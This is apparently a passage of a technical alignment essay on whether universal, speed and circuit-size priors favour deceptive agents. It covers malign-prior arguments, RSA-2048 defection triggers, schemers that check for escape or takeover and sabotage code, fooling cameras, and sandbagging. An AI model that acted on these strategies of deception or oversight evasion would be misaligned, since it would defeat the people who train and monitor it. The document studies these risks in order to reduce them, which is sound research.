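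The inhabitants also have to choose our camera's data from everything they could imitate. If they chose at random according to the universal prior, they would pick our data with a probability of about 2^−(w + c). Their program would then need v + a + w + c bits, and it would always lose to the direct one. But they have no reason to imitate data that nobody uses. Suppose the data streams that people use for important decisions, with this prior, have a combined weight of 2^−g. Choosing only among those streams multiplies the probability of each by 2^g, and the total falls to

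v + a + w + c − g

So the inhabitants outweigh the direct program if g > v + a. Mark Xu and others call this saving of g bits the "anthropic update".

#### The cost of the inhabitants

To estimate v, Mark Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few fixed rules. Programmers have written it in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. He takes the smallest figure because the inhabitants would concentrate on predictors whose reference machine gives their universe a short program. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading the output, which makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits. His overall range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. Among programs that do anything interesting, Christiano put the weight of such universes above one in a million or one in a billion, which corresponds to 20 or 30 bits for v and a together.

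Intelligent life appears late, so the program also has to specify a late time at which to start reading. Mark Xu replies that some very large numbers have short descriptions, and that a direct program must also wait a long time before a camera exists. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, still lists late times among the obstacles. Writing intelligence into the code would avoid the wait, but he thinks a program that did so would be longer than one that points to our predictor.

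A civilization's decision to try to influence other universes may take few bits to specify. In the comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Christiano notes that a civilization that makes the attempt with a probability of only 1% loses just 7 bits. Cohen objects that sensible agents don't choose at random, so a civilization that puts 1% of its values on influencing other universes wouldn't usually devote itself to that aim with a probability of 1%. He thinks Christiano's story relies on several such steps, where a lucky guess replaces what the inhabitants would sensibly do.

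Cohen's main objection is that the inhabitants of a program's universe can't observe which events in it produce output, because the program's machine only writes to its output tape. He describes a small machine with 80 possible situations, in each of which it might write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. That gives 3^80 possible output rules. Guessing the right one would take about 127 bits, and the inhabitants can't improve their chances by being more intelligent.

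Christiano answers that the inhabitants don't need to identify the exact output rule. They can ignore the rules they can't influence and send the same message through many channels at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or building a quadrillion cameras. He adds that any program that reads an ordinary camera also needs a complicated output rule to find it. He thinks far more rules would pick up a signal designed to be noticed than would pick up one particular camera on Earth. Cohen was not convinced that the inhabitants would know enough to design such a signal.

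#### The cost of finding the data

Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, call this the Cartesian Demon argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might have staged everything he saw. They say Christiano goes wrong at the start, where he says that finding the camera takes so many bits that there is room for a shorter explanation. The inhabitants have to find the camera too, so those bits add equally to the length of both programs.

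They are right that c appears on both sides of the comparison. Cancelling it leaves g, but some of g comes from c. Wyeth explains the saving by noting that, under the universal prior, observations could equally come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The direct program therefore needs bits to point to a sensor attached to a decision-maker. The inhabitants care only about decision-makers, so they don't need most of those bits.

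Cohen and Hutter also propose a third program, which has no inhabitants and samples directly from the data streams that matter to important decisions. If describing which streams count as important takes q bits, the program's total is q + w + c − g. It gets the same saving as the inhabitants, and it outweighs them if q < v + a. Cohen and Hutter think q is clearly smaller, because their program doesn't need beings willing to undertake a resource-intensive scheme that they can never check.

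Christiano had already argued that q would be large. To specify which data streams matter, the program must describe the universal prior inside itself, including the reference machine, and he thinks this usually takes more bits than describing a simple universe with life in it. Cohen answers that the inhabitants must reconstruct the same prior and so face the same overhead. But their program doesn't have to contain the reconstruction, because they work it out while the program runs, and a description-length prior doesn't penalize running time. Search is shorter than a table for the same reason. The inhabitants still depend on v and a being small, and on their guesses being good.

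Mark Xu estimates g by guessing that one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits a given civilization, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Together these save 30 to 40 bits. If v + a is 20 to 30 bits, as Christiano estimates, the inhabitants usually win, by up to 20 bits. They lose by about 100 bits under Mark Xu's own estimate of 128 bits for the universe and 7 more for the decision to try.

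He also suggests that it takes at least a megabyte of information to specify that someone is using the prior for an important decision. If all of this counted towards g, the inhabitants would win easily. But g can't exceed w + c, because choosing our data can't take fewer than zero bits, so all of it could count only if the direct program were also at least a megabyte long. The direct program might be far shorter if our universe has short laws and a simple start, unless it must also list the outcomes of many random events. These estimates are guesses, and changing them within the range people have proposed changes the winner.

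Wei Dai, in a reply that Wyeth quotes, supposes that the inhabitants run many copies of our world. If each copy has about the same weight as the original, a trillion copies together have a 40-bit advantage. Wyeth responds that a program also has to specify when the inhabitants interfere. Few moments have short descriptions, so the longer we observe no interference, the less weight such programs keep. Their weight falls slowly, though, and the inhabitants might still affect predictions for many years.

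Wyeth used to reject the whole argument but now finds no obvious flaw in its logic. The universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It therefore assigns low probability to the data coming from a sensor attached to a predictor, even though any predictor that exists should expect that. Wyeth still thinks the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, because the other universe has to satisfy so many conditions.

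#### Predicting who uses the prior

nostalgebraist raises another difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The inhabitants live inside a program, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. They can study only people who use some computable substitute. Any substitute worth using would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is very slow. The inhabitants would therefore have little influence over the computable substitutes, even though they could influence the universal prior.

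Simulating the predictor also reveals its decisions to them too late. If they simulate a world whose predictor runs their own universe as one of its programs, the simulated copy of their universe runs more slowly than they do. By the time they see that copy affect a decision, they have already passed the point at which they could have changed the output.

A commenter answers that people can often influence a decision without simulating it exactly. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without simulating the whole government. The commenter also defends the universal prior as an idealization like those theorists use in other fields. In reply, nostalgebraist compares the problem to the flow of air around a wing, where leaving out a very thin layer at the surface gives the wrong answer about the whole flow. A small approximation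 error might likewise remove the effect. Rough knowledge could be enough for the inhabitants, but nobody has shown how much they would need.

If they did gain most of the weight, the guarantee on total loss wouldn't prevent a few well-chosen errors. Suppose the direct program is 1,000 bits long and the predictor gives the truth a probability of 1 in 1,000 whenever the inhabitants interfere. Each such error adds about 10 bits of loss, so the guarantee allows up to 100 of them. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant relies on this kind of guarantee for a predictor limited to short and reasonably fast programs. Another objects that an agent can wait indefinitely and make its false prediction when doing so serves its goals.

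### Whether a goal costs bits or saves them

The comparison between the two universes is also a calculation of d. The inhabited program is longer than the direct one by

d = v + a − g

The inhabitants' goals don't appear in this formula because evolution produces them while the program runs. Mark Xu uses this to answer the objection that a program which predicts well and then turns malign must be longer than one that just predicts well. An explicit instruction to switch would add length, but the code doesn't need one because the inhabitants work out the strategy themselves.

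A program like D, whose code contains a planner and a goal, can't avoid the cost in this way. A separate argument by Cohen and Hutter suggests that D also needs extra machinery. They consider a part of a predictor that pursues accuracy by choosing what to think about. This part could learn one of two models of its own actions. The first covers only their effects inside the computation, and the second also covers effects on the outside world. Both models fit its experience, because its actions have never visibly affected anything outside before the computation finished. The first is simpler, so the part would learn that one and have no reason to try to influence the world.

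Cohen and Hutter argue that even a predictor that already has a detailed model of the Earth, including the computer it runs on, needs extra bits to connect an agent's possible actions to that model. They say the model covers only the actions the computer really takes, whereas an agent choosing between actions must also predict what would happen if it took a different one.

This adds machinery to D and increases d. I expect the effect to be smaller if the training data included the consequences of the predictor's earlier outputs.

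 An accurate predictor with no goals about the world would then need the same connection, and its cost would cancel.

Hubinger argues for a negative d on the grounds that an agent can derive the training goal instead of storing it. The strength of this argument depends on how long the goal is. Deriving the goal can shorten the program only slightly in mazes, where "reach the exit" is already short, but could shorten it much more for a goal such as "give the answer that a panel of human raters would prefer".

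Small differences in d have large effects on the agentic share:

| d | Agentic share in the maze example |
|---|---|
| −10 | 99.9% |
| −3 | 89% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

Even determining which of S and D is more common requires knowing the sign of d. The top and bottom rows differ by twenty bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text.

### Dependence on the machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of an interpreter, a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. For two machines U and V there is therefore a constant k such that, for every string x,

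|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ k

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on U. The constant doesn't depend on x, so it matters little for strings whose shortest programs run to millions of bits. But a constant of k bits can change the relative weight of two programs by a factor of up to 2^(2k), since one may gain k bits while the other loses them.

To illustrate the effect of an interpreter, Mark Xu describes an invented language in which programmers must type every character ten times. The shortest version of nearly every long program starts with Python's "exec" command, which runs ordinary Python text, and then continues in normal Python. If the language had some safety property that Python lacked, its shortest programs would lose that property in the same way.

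Even a modest constant can be larger than the differences that matter here. The shortest and longest versions of the Game of Life he mentions differ by 90 bytes, or 720 bits, while the estimates of g from his explicit probabilities are at most 40 bits.

A machine that favours agents is easy to build. Suppose V reads one bit first, then runs the agent D if the bit is 0 and passes the rest of the program to U if it is 1. V is universal because it can run anything U can with one extra bit. On V, D takes 1 bit and S takes 401, so D has 2^400 times the weight of S. Building in S instead of D also gives a legitimate universal prior, but S then has the 1-bit program and the agentic share is about 2^−(400 + d).

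More data wouldn't correct this as long as S and D make the same predictions. Rejecting V as contrived would require a standard for which machines are natural. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any probability distribution can be described as a preference for simplicity, because one can always design a code that gives its most probable strings the shortest descriptions. They also cite a result that universal priors can distribute their weight arbitrarily over the sequences of any fixed length.

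The choice of machine affects the malign-prior argument in two ways. It determines which universes have short programs, and it affects whom the inhabitants of those universes try to influence, since they choose partly by which machine makes their own universe short. Mark Xu considers making the machine depend on precise details of our history, so that the inhabitants would have to simulate that history to know which machine we use, and no civilization could count on a large advantage. He notes that this may fail if the inhabitants of some universes can simulate our history with little computation or coordinate with those of other universes.

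### Length relative to existing information

Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing absolute simplicity with a measure of how accessible a program is from an "information vantage point", meaning all the information the learner already has. The length of a piece of information is then the length of the shortest pointer to it. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with nothing else to go on needs the whole text, while someone with the right software can use a compressed file. Someone with an internet connection needs only a short download command, and someone who knows the play needs only its name.

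Formally, they give a universal machine access to the existing information and apply Solomonoff's rule to programs that can consult it. They prove that another predictor can outperform this one only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. A program that happens to include next year's sports results would do better, but nobody can obtain that program in advance.

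This would change the length of every maze program. If a standard path-finding program is already on the disk, S might need 20 bits for a pointer to it instead of 400 for the whole method, and S would then be shorter than R for 7 or more types of maze. D could use the same pointer, so the change in d would depend on the goals. If the disk also held a written description of the training goal, that goal would take few bits to specify, which would remove much of what an agent saves by deriving it. A library of texts about agents with other goals would likewise reduce the bits needed to specify D's goal.

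The comparison between universes would change too. If the files describe our physics, the camera and the computer, w + c becomes much smaller, and g can't exceed w + c. The inhabitants have no chance once w + c falls below v + a. The files might also contain the Game of Life, which would reduce v, but a would stay the same because no file makes a civilization more likely to attempt the scheme.

This proposal replaces part of the arbitrary choice of machine with a fact about the learner's information. Someone still has to choose the machine that reads that information, and two learners with different information can give agentic programs different shares of the weight, even when they consider the same set of programs.

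## Speed priors

The universal prior gives a program the same weight whether it finishes in ten steps or in 10^100. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that this prior assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative also lowers a program's weight as its running time grows. Searching takes time, and an agent that predicts only as a means to another goal has extra reasoning to do, so a speed prior could make both search programs and such agents much rarer. The size of the effect depends on how steeply the weight falls with time, and it is small under Schmidhuber's prior.

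### Levin's Kt and Schmidhuber's prior

Leonid Levin combined length and time in a single number. The Levin complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log2 t(p, x) }, over all programs p that output x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to output x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit of code. A run of a million steps therefore costs about 20 bits, and a run of 10^100 steps costs only 332.

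Schmidhuber's prior comes from FAST, a procedure he had described earlier in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. FAST runs all programs in a series of phases. In phase i, every program p of at most i bits gets 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's time. A program that needs t steps finishes in the first phase whose number is at least ℓ(p) + log2 t. In the maze example, the search program S has 400 bits and takes 2^20 steps, so it finishes in phase 420. The rules R have 600 bits and take 200 steps, so they finish in phase 608. The table T finishes in phase 10,004.

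Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, and Schmidhuber gives it half the weight. The prior is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^−i × (sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over the programs that output x in phase i), summed over all phases i

He based this on a postulate that the strings FAST can't produce within time t should have a total probability inversely proportional to t.

One can also sample from this prior by tossing a coin. If the first heads comes on toss i, the machine gets an initial allowance of 2^i steps. Each time it reads another bit of its program, a coin toss supplies the bit and the allowance halves. The run ends when the allowance runs out. For a given program of L bits to run for t steps, the tosses must spell out that program, which has probability 2^−L, and the allowance must leave t steps after L halvings, which has probability roughly 1 / (2^L × t). The product is 2^−2L / t, so program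 length is penalized twice.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove this formula up to a constant factor and define a variant in which length counts once:

S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^−2ℓ(p) / t(p, x)

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p) / t(p, x)

A program that is one bit shorter can run for twice as long and keep the same weight under S_Kt, or four times as long under S_Fast, Schmidhuber's original prior. S_Fast therefore penalizes running time half as much, relative to length, as S_Kt does.

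The agent D is d bits longer than the non-agentic program S and runs for 1.25 times as long. If these two programs have nearly all the weight, the agentic share is 1 / (1 + 1.25 × 2^d) under S_Kt and 1 / (1 + 1.25 × 2^(2d)) under S_Fast.

| d | Universal prior | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 89% | 86% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| 3 | 11% | 9% | 1% |

A difference of one bit in d matters more than D's quarter of a million extra steps. Schmidhuber's prior even makes the agent more common than the universal prior does when d is −3, because it doubles the reward for a short program. (The S_Fast column uses the approximate formula. FAST works in whole phases, so with d = 0 the agent finishes one phase after S, and its exact share is one third.)

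### Prediction guarantees

Filan and colleagues proved the first general bounds on how well speed priors predict. Suppose that some random process generates the data, and that a program running in polynomial time can calculate the process's probabilities to within a constant factor. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Let m be the expected total loss of a predictor that knows the process, after n observations. A predictor based on S_Kt then has an expected loss of at most

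m + 2b + 2√(b × m)

where b grows no faster than a multiple of log n. If the process is deterministic and correct predictions cost nothing, m is zero and the predictor makes at most logarithmically many errors.

Filan and colleagues prove the same logarithmic bound for S_Fast on deterministic data, but not on random data, because S_Fast counts program length twice. A program that reproduces n fair coin tosses has to contain about n bits, and counting those bits again adds a term to the bound that grows as fast as n, so the bound doesn't rule out an error at every step. They suspect that S_Fast does worse on random data, but they leave the question open.

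Both priors have another property that could exclude agents, but D isn't slow enough for it to matter. If one program outputs the first n symbols within f(n) steps, then programs that need more than g(n) steps lose all their relative weight as n grows, provided that f(n)/g(n) goes to zero. D takes 1.25 times as long as S over any number of mazes. For an agent that worked out its strategy once and remembered it, this ratio would fall towards 1.

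Neither prior is practical to compute. With the method that Filan and colleagues give, a close approximation generally takes exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt. They also prove, with an argument like Putnam's, that no polynomial-time approximation exists for either. On data that a fast program can generate, S_Fast takes only polynomial time and S_Kt exponential time. S_Kt has the better guarantee but is harder to use, and any preference for speed in machine learning has to come from something cruder than either prior.

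### Logarithmic and linear charges

The search program S takes about 5,243 times as long as R, but under Kt the extra time adds only 12.4 bits. Kt still favors S by about 188 bits, compared with 200 under the universal prior.

Suppose instead that every step costs a fixed number of bits, λ, so that a program's weight is 2^−(ℓ(p) + λt). This is closer to what an engineer pays, since twice as much computation takes about twice as much electricity. With λ = 0.001, the order changes:

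| Program | Length + log2 of time | Length + 0.001 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Table T | 10,003.3 | 10,000.0 |
| Rules R | 607.6 | 600.2 |
| Search S | 420.0 | 1,448.6 |
| Agent D | 420.3 + d | 1,710.7 + d |

The rules now beat the search by about 848 bits. The crossover comes where the 200 bits that S saves equal the cost of its extra steps:

λ = 200 / (1,048,576 − 200) ≈ 0.00019 bits per step

The two kinds of penalty also affect the agent very differently. D's extra 262,144 steps add 0.32 bits under the logarithmic penalty and about 262 bits under the linear one. The logarithmic increase is small because it depends only on the ratio of the two running times, and D takes only a quarter longer. The linear increase depends on the difference between them, which is large because searching mazes takes so many steps.

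A linear time penalty can count against the agent without ruling out search. With λ = 0.0001, the totals are 505 bits for S, 600 for R and 531 + d for D. S beats R comfortably, and it beats D unless D's goal makes D more than 26 bits shorter. Strengthening the logarithmic penalty is less effective. The logarithm of the time would have to be multiplied by about 16 to bring R level with S, and even then D's penalty would be only 5 bits larger than S's. When the linear penalty is strong enough to bring R level with S, D's penalty is 50 bits larger.

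The logarithmic penalty on running time may still be enough to exclude the inhabited universes that make the universal prior look malign, because simulating a universe can be enormously slower. The estimates by Christiano and Mark Xu gave the inhabitants an advantage of up to 20 bits. Under S_Kt, a direct program of the same length as before would cancel this advantage if it ran about a million times faster than the simulation. Under S_Fast, which counts the 20 bits twice, it would have to run about a trillion times faster. A program that models only the camera's surroundings could well be that fast, but it might be longer than one that simulates our whole universe, and the extra length would lower its weight.

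### Time without length

As the linear charge rises, the rules eventually lose as well. The table saves 190 steps compared with R but needs 9,400 more bits, so it wins once a step costs more than about 49.5 bits. Leaving D aside, the winners are:

| Bits per step | Winner |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.00019 | Search S |
| 0.00019 to 49.5 | Rules R |
| More than 49.5 | Table T |

If each program's weight is 1/t, where t is its running time, the table has 20 times the weight of the rules and more than 100,000 times the weight of the search program. The agentic share among these four programs is then close to zero, but the chance of solving a new type of maze is also close to zero, because the table has no entry for it.

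Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) treats this as the main reason to keep a substantial penalty on length. It also gives a mathematical reason, which is that running time alone doesn't define a probability distribution over Turing machine programs, since padding gives infinitely many programs the same running time. Counting the gates in a circuit avoids this problem because the number of gates is itself a kind of length.

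A speed prior can cause similar failures without producing a complete table. Hubinger imagines a predictor for balls bouncing inside a cube. If the balls in the training data collide only with their near neighbours, the fastest program never checks for collisions between distant balls, so it fails once the balls mix. A program might also write out the contents of a loop only as many times as the training examples require, then fail on an example that needs one more repetition. Hubinger acknowledges that more varied data would help in both cases.

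Filtering out programs that fail on new data doesn't solve the problem. Paul Colognese's *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) suggests combining a speed prior with such a filter, so that only programs that generalize would survive. A commenter replies that most programs that pass would be the same tables with just enough entries added to pass.

A table isn't always the fastest program, either. Even a well-designed circuit needs about log2 n layers of gates to look up one of n entries, so a rule that reads a single bit of the input can be quicker. A commenter on Hubinger's post makes this point and also proposes penalizing wire length, since a big table takes up space and a signal needs time to cross it. Hubinger answers that realistic tasks rarely have rules as quick as a lookup.

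### Storing a goal or working it out

A charge that combines speed and length should make deceptive agents rare, according to *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous post from April 2022. It compares three programs that all search for good actions:

- The honest optimizer stores a goal that matches the training task and pursues it.
- The simple deceptive optimizer stores only some very short goal and, like the deceptive model in Hubinger's talk, works out the training goal on every run.
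- The fast deceptive optimizer stores both goals and a test for whether training is over, such as whether anyone has published the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knows how to factor. It pursues the training goal until the test succeeds.

The fast deceptive optimizer is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so it gets less weight under any mix of length and time penalties. The simple deceptive optimizer is shorter than the honest one but slower. Its weight relative to the honest one depends on whether the penalty for storing the training goal is larger than the penalty for working it out again on each run.

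The author expects a speed prior to penalize storing a fact less than rediscovering it by search, because a program that searches also has to consider several wrong candidates. Chess software seems to offer some evidence. Better heuristics have greatly improved chess programs at fixed computing power, and a program without a few years' worth of these improvements would need many times the computation to keep up. This shows that stored knowledge can save a lot of time, but it doesn't determine the penalty per step in bits, and the author calls the intuition vague.

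In the maze example, S and D correspond roughly to the honest optimizer and the simple deceptive one. Suppose D's shorter goal saves 10 bits. Under the logarithmic penalty, S gets more prior weight only if D takes more than 1,024 times as long, so D would have to spend almost its whole run working out what to do. Under a linear penalty of 0.001 bits per step, 10,000 extra steps cancel D's 10-bit advantage. The argument therefore works much more easily under a linear penalty than under Kt.

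Hubinger discussed the argument at length with the author and remained sceptical. In his own post he accepts that planning to deceive is an extra step, but he doubts that anyone can tell whether the time an honest program saves outweighs its additional length. He also says that a program with memory could work out the training goal once and store the answer, and would then need time only to look it up. The author agrees that the speed penalty may disappear if a network can carry memories from one episode to the next, and recommends avoiding such memory.

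Hubinger also objects that a speed prior could select a fast outer program that searches for an inner program and chooses it mainly for its simplicity. The quickest way to find a program that works may be to try the ones that are easiest to specify, which are short. The April post argues that this nesting probably couldn't continue through many levels, because each inner search would have to find something much better than the outer search could have found with a little more effort.

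Commenters on the April post questioned how it divides up an agent. One thought that the three sketches assume a general planner into which any goal can be inserted, and doubted that gradient descent produces one. The author replied that a goal made of many heuristics spread through the network would take up even more space, which would strengthen the case against deception. It isn't clear that this strengthens the case, since the honest optimizer's goal might also consist of many heuristics and so take up more space too.

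The same commenter gave the example of an AI system that is trained to guard diamonds while people judge its work through cameras, and that might learn to fool the cameras. The author conceded that a speed prior wouldn't prevent this, because the system would be pursuing the wrong goal directly, with no separate goal to hide.

Another commenter argued that the deceptive optimizer does hardly any extra work, because a competent planner has to understand its environment anyway, and that may already include most of the work of finding out what training rewards. The author answered that an honest program could benefit in the same way. It could store the short goal "find out what people want here and do it" and skip the step of deciding that this serves some other purpose. With a customer service chatbot, for example, both programs would discover that customers like politeness, but only the deceptive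 one would first reason about how politeness might eventually lead to more paperclips. If such a general goal really is short, d is close to zero, and even a tiny speed penalty favours the honest program.

### How much extra reasoning scheming takes

Carlsmith divides a schemer's extra reasoning into three parts. The schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and it has to check whether it is time to escape or take over. It may also try to undermine human control in the meantime, for example by putting hidden flaws into the code it writes, which requires a plan for not getting caught.

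He thinks deciding to do well in training may be easy, but checking for opportunities could be much harder if people set traps. He compares the checking to deciding whether to start a coup in a heavily monitored state where the police keep inviting people to join fake ones. A model that waits too long gives people time to improve their safeguards, while one that puts too much effort into checking does worse in training. It may also have to check repeatedly, whereas it could decide once to do well and store that conclusion. Sabotage would be harder still, but a model can do without it, just as a spy in the Manhattan Project can behave like any other employee until the right moment.

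Carlsmith also makes a rough calculation, assuming that a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and that deciding to do well in training takes at least ten of those steps. Scheming then uses at least about 0.1% of the computation available for the task. He also assumes that representing a more complicated goal, such as honesty, takes at most a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001%. He would find it strange for the smaller percentage to outweigh the larger one, so he guesses that scheming loses more in speed than it gains in simplicity.

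Comparing percentages also requires an exchange rate between parameters and steps. The schemer saves a million parameters but takes ten more steps, so it comes out ahead only if a step counts for less than 100,000 parameters. Treating equal percentages as equally important makes each step count as much as 100 million parameters, a thousand times the break-even rate. Kt gives the opposite result, because making a run 0.1% longer adds about 0.0014 bits, and saving even one bit of description would outweigh that. Carlsmith mentions other toy calculations in which the simpler goal saves only about 100 parameters. That would lower the break-even rate to ten parameters per step, but Kt would still favor the schemer.

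The total speed penalty depends as much on how many steps the reasoning adds as on the penalty per step. In the maze example, D's reasoning makes each run 25% longer. If it added only 0.1%, or about 1,049 steps, the linear penalty of 0.001 bits per step would total about 1 bit instead of 262. A goal that saved two bits would then be enough for D to beat S.

Carlsmith lists several reasons why even 0.1% could be too high. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or remember its decision from an earlier run. Storing the decision in its parameters would save time but add length. Further training might also entrench the stored habit of doing well and remove the goal that originally led to it.

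He also warns that real training may not be sensitive enough for either percentage to matter, even though a prior can favor one program by a fraction of a bit. The length of the scratchpad where a model writes out its reasoning, or when engineers stop training, could easily have a larger effect.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, make this worry more pressing. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* includes a guess that speed penalties don't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. It predicts that if such a model began its scratchpad with a short passage of scheming, training wouldn't remove the passage, even with a mild penalty on length. A prediction about an experiment isn't evidence by itself, but a few sentences would add little to the length of a long chain of thought,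 and many models of this kind have more room for reasoning than they need.

### The price of a strong speed charge

Engineers can pressure a model to compute less, but they have to penalize the right measure of computation. Colognese distinguishes penalizing the longest run from penalizing the average run. Suppose S needs a million steps for the hardest mazes and a thousand for the easy ones. An agent that waited for an easy maze could spend hundreds of thousands of steps scheming without increasing the longest run. A penalty on the average would count those steps, so he prefers it, even though the maximum is easier to control, for example by limiting the size of a network.

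He and the April post both suggest letting a network run several times on each problem and feeding its output back in as a scratchpad. Training starts with very few runs and adds more only when performance is too poor. If the honest program needs fewer runs than the deceptive one, training should find the honest one first. This depends on small increments, because if each additional run adds far more computation than the difference between what the two programs need, both become possible at the same time.

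Colognese also considers networks that can give an answer from an early layer, with a penalty for using later ones. This adds little computation to training and penalizes computation on each problem separately. But the penalty is hard to set, because it has no effect if it's too low and may stop the network from doing computation the task needs if it's too high. A network that was already deceptive might also make its early answers worse on purpose so that it could use more layers.

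Hubinger mainly doubts that a strongly speed-biased system could compete with an ordinary one. He appeals to *double descent*, a pattern researchers have found when training networks of increasing size. Test error first falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which the network can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. If a smaller network counts as a faster one, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one at the peak, where it generalizes worst. The April post disagrees with him about how much this matters in practice and suggests that a moderate speed penalty would do little harm. The penalty would also let developers train on more episodes with the same budget.

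There are good reasons to doubt that double descent settles the matter. A commenter on Hubinger's post notes that the experiments mostly vary network width, which adds parallel computation but hardly changes the time from input to output. Hubinger says that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so a penalty on depth might barely hurt performance. Rohin Shah, whom Carlsmith cites, points out that current models don't fit all their training data. These replies suggest that penalizing depth would do little harm to performance, but they leave open how much harm penalizing total computation would do. An agent can do its extra reasoning in parallel, which a penalty on depth alone wouldn't count.

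## Circuit-size priors

A penalty on gates counts parallel reasoning in full, because every gate adds to the total. It also combines a penalty on length with one on running time, since circuits have no loops and each repeated step of a search needs its own gates. Tables also incur a large penalty. A program can read one row of a table and ignore the rest, but a circuit must contain the wiring for every row, since the next input might need any of them.

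In the maze example, the search S did well under description length because its loop takes few bits to write, and the table T did well under running time because it reads only one entry. Neither advantage carries over to gates. Each type of maze adds 50 gates to T and 10 to the rules R, while S stays the same size:

| Types of maze | T | R | S | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,048,576 | R |
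| 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,048,576 | R |
| 104,857 | 5,242,850 | 1,048,570 | 1,048,576 | R |
| 104,858 | 5,242,900 | 1,048,580 | 1,048,576 | S |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,048,576 | S |

Search becomes the smaller circuit only beyond 104,857 types, whereas 134 were enough under description length. The crossover now depends on how many steps the search takes. If it took 2^15 steps instead of 2^20, its circuit would be smaller than R's from 3,277 types.

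A prior over circuits must do more than halve a circuit's weight for each extra gate, because the number of different circuits with g gates grows much faster than 2^g and the total weight would be infinite. One prior with a finite total comes from building circuits at random. The number of gates is the number of coin tosses it takes to get heads. Each gate then gets a random one of the 16 possible operations on two bits, and two random connections to input bits or earlier gates. In a circuit of about a million gates, each further gate lowers the log prior by about 45 bits: 1 for the coin, 4 for the operation and 20 for each connection. The agent D's 262,144 extra gates therefore lower its log prior by almost 12 million bits compared with S. The same extra reasoning lowered it by 0.32 bits under Kt and 262 bits under the linear time charge.

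That comparison uses S and D as given. The smallest circuit for the task might resemble neither, and most of the debate about gates concerns that circuit.

### Christiano's question

In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. His example was the smallest circuit that predicts his own behaviour to some level of accuracy. He suspected not. If a daemon uses complicated reasoning to conclude that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and start from that conclusion. The smaller circuit would also be unable to decide to stop predicting well. Abram Demski replied in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) that he thought such a case would be harder to make for the speed prior, which penalizes time logarithmically.

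For circuits with separable parts, it is easy to prove that the smallest circuit contains no daemon. Suppose one part computes a good prediction p(x), another computes an output q(x) that serves a daemon's own goal, and a third computes a bit b(x) that decides between them. The circuit outputs p(x) if b(x) is 1 and q(x) if it is 0. If b(x) is 1 on every input in the problem, then deleting b, q and the gates that choose between p and q gives a smaller circuit with the same outputs, so the original wasn't the smallest. The proof also works if the problem allows some errors. If b(x) were 0 on a few inputs and q predicted worse than p there, the deletion would make the circuit both smaller and more accurate.

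A similar argument applies to the deceptive model in Hubinger's talk, which stores a short goal and works out the training goal on every run. If that reasoning doesn't depend on the input, it gives the same result every time, so the smallest circuit will have the result wired in. Wiring it in adds no gates and can even remove some, since an AND gate with one input fixed at 1 just passes on the other. Working out the training goal could have a shorter description than storing it, but it never takes fewer gates.

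These arguments don't settle Christiano's question, because an agent need not have separable parts. He also had a broader intuition that if a daemon solves the problem, the computation that solves it must be somewhere inside the daemon, as a smaller circuit. But the useful computation and the scheming may share most of their gates. In an extreme case, someone might have scrambled the circuit cryptographically, so that no efficient procedure could extract a smaller circuit that still solved the problem. One commenter replied that efficiency is irrelevant, since only the existence of a smaller circuit matters. That's true, but the obvious inefficient procedure, trying every smaller circuit, finds the smallest one without showing whether it is a daemon. A proof needs some other reason why a smaller circuit must exist.

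It would also need a definition of "daemon", which Christiano considered the most serious difficulty. A commenter suggested that a circuit contains a daemon if it does more optimization than the problem requires, but also gave the counterexample of predicting a strong chess player whose moves are random 5% of the time. The smallest circuit that predicts this player well won't memorize the random moves, so it will play better chess than the player. It optimizes more than it needs to, but nobody would call it a daemon for that reason.

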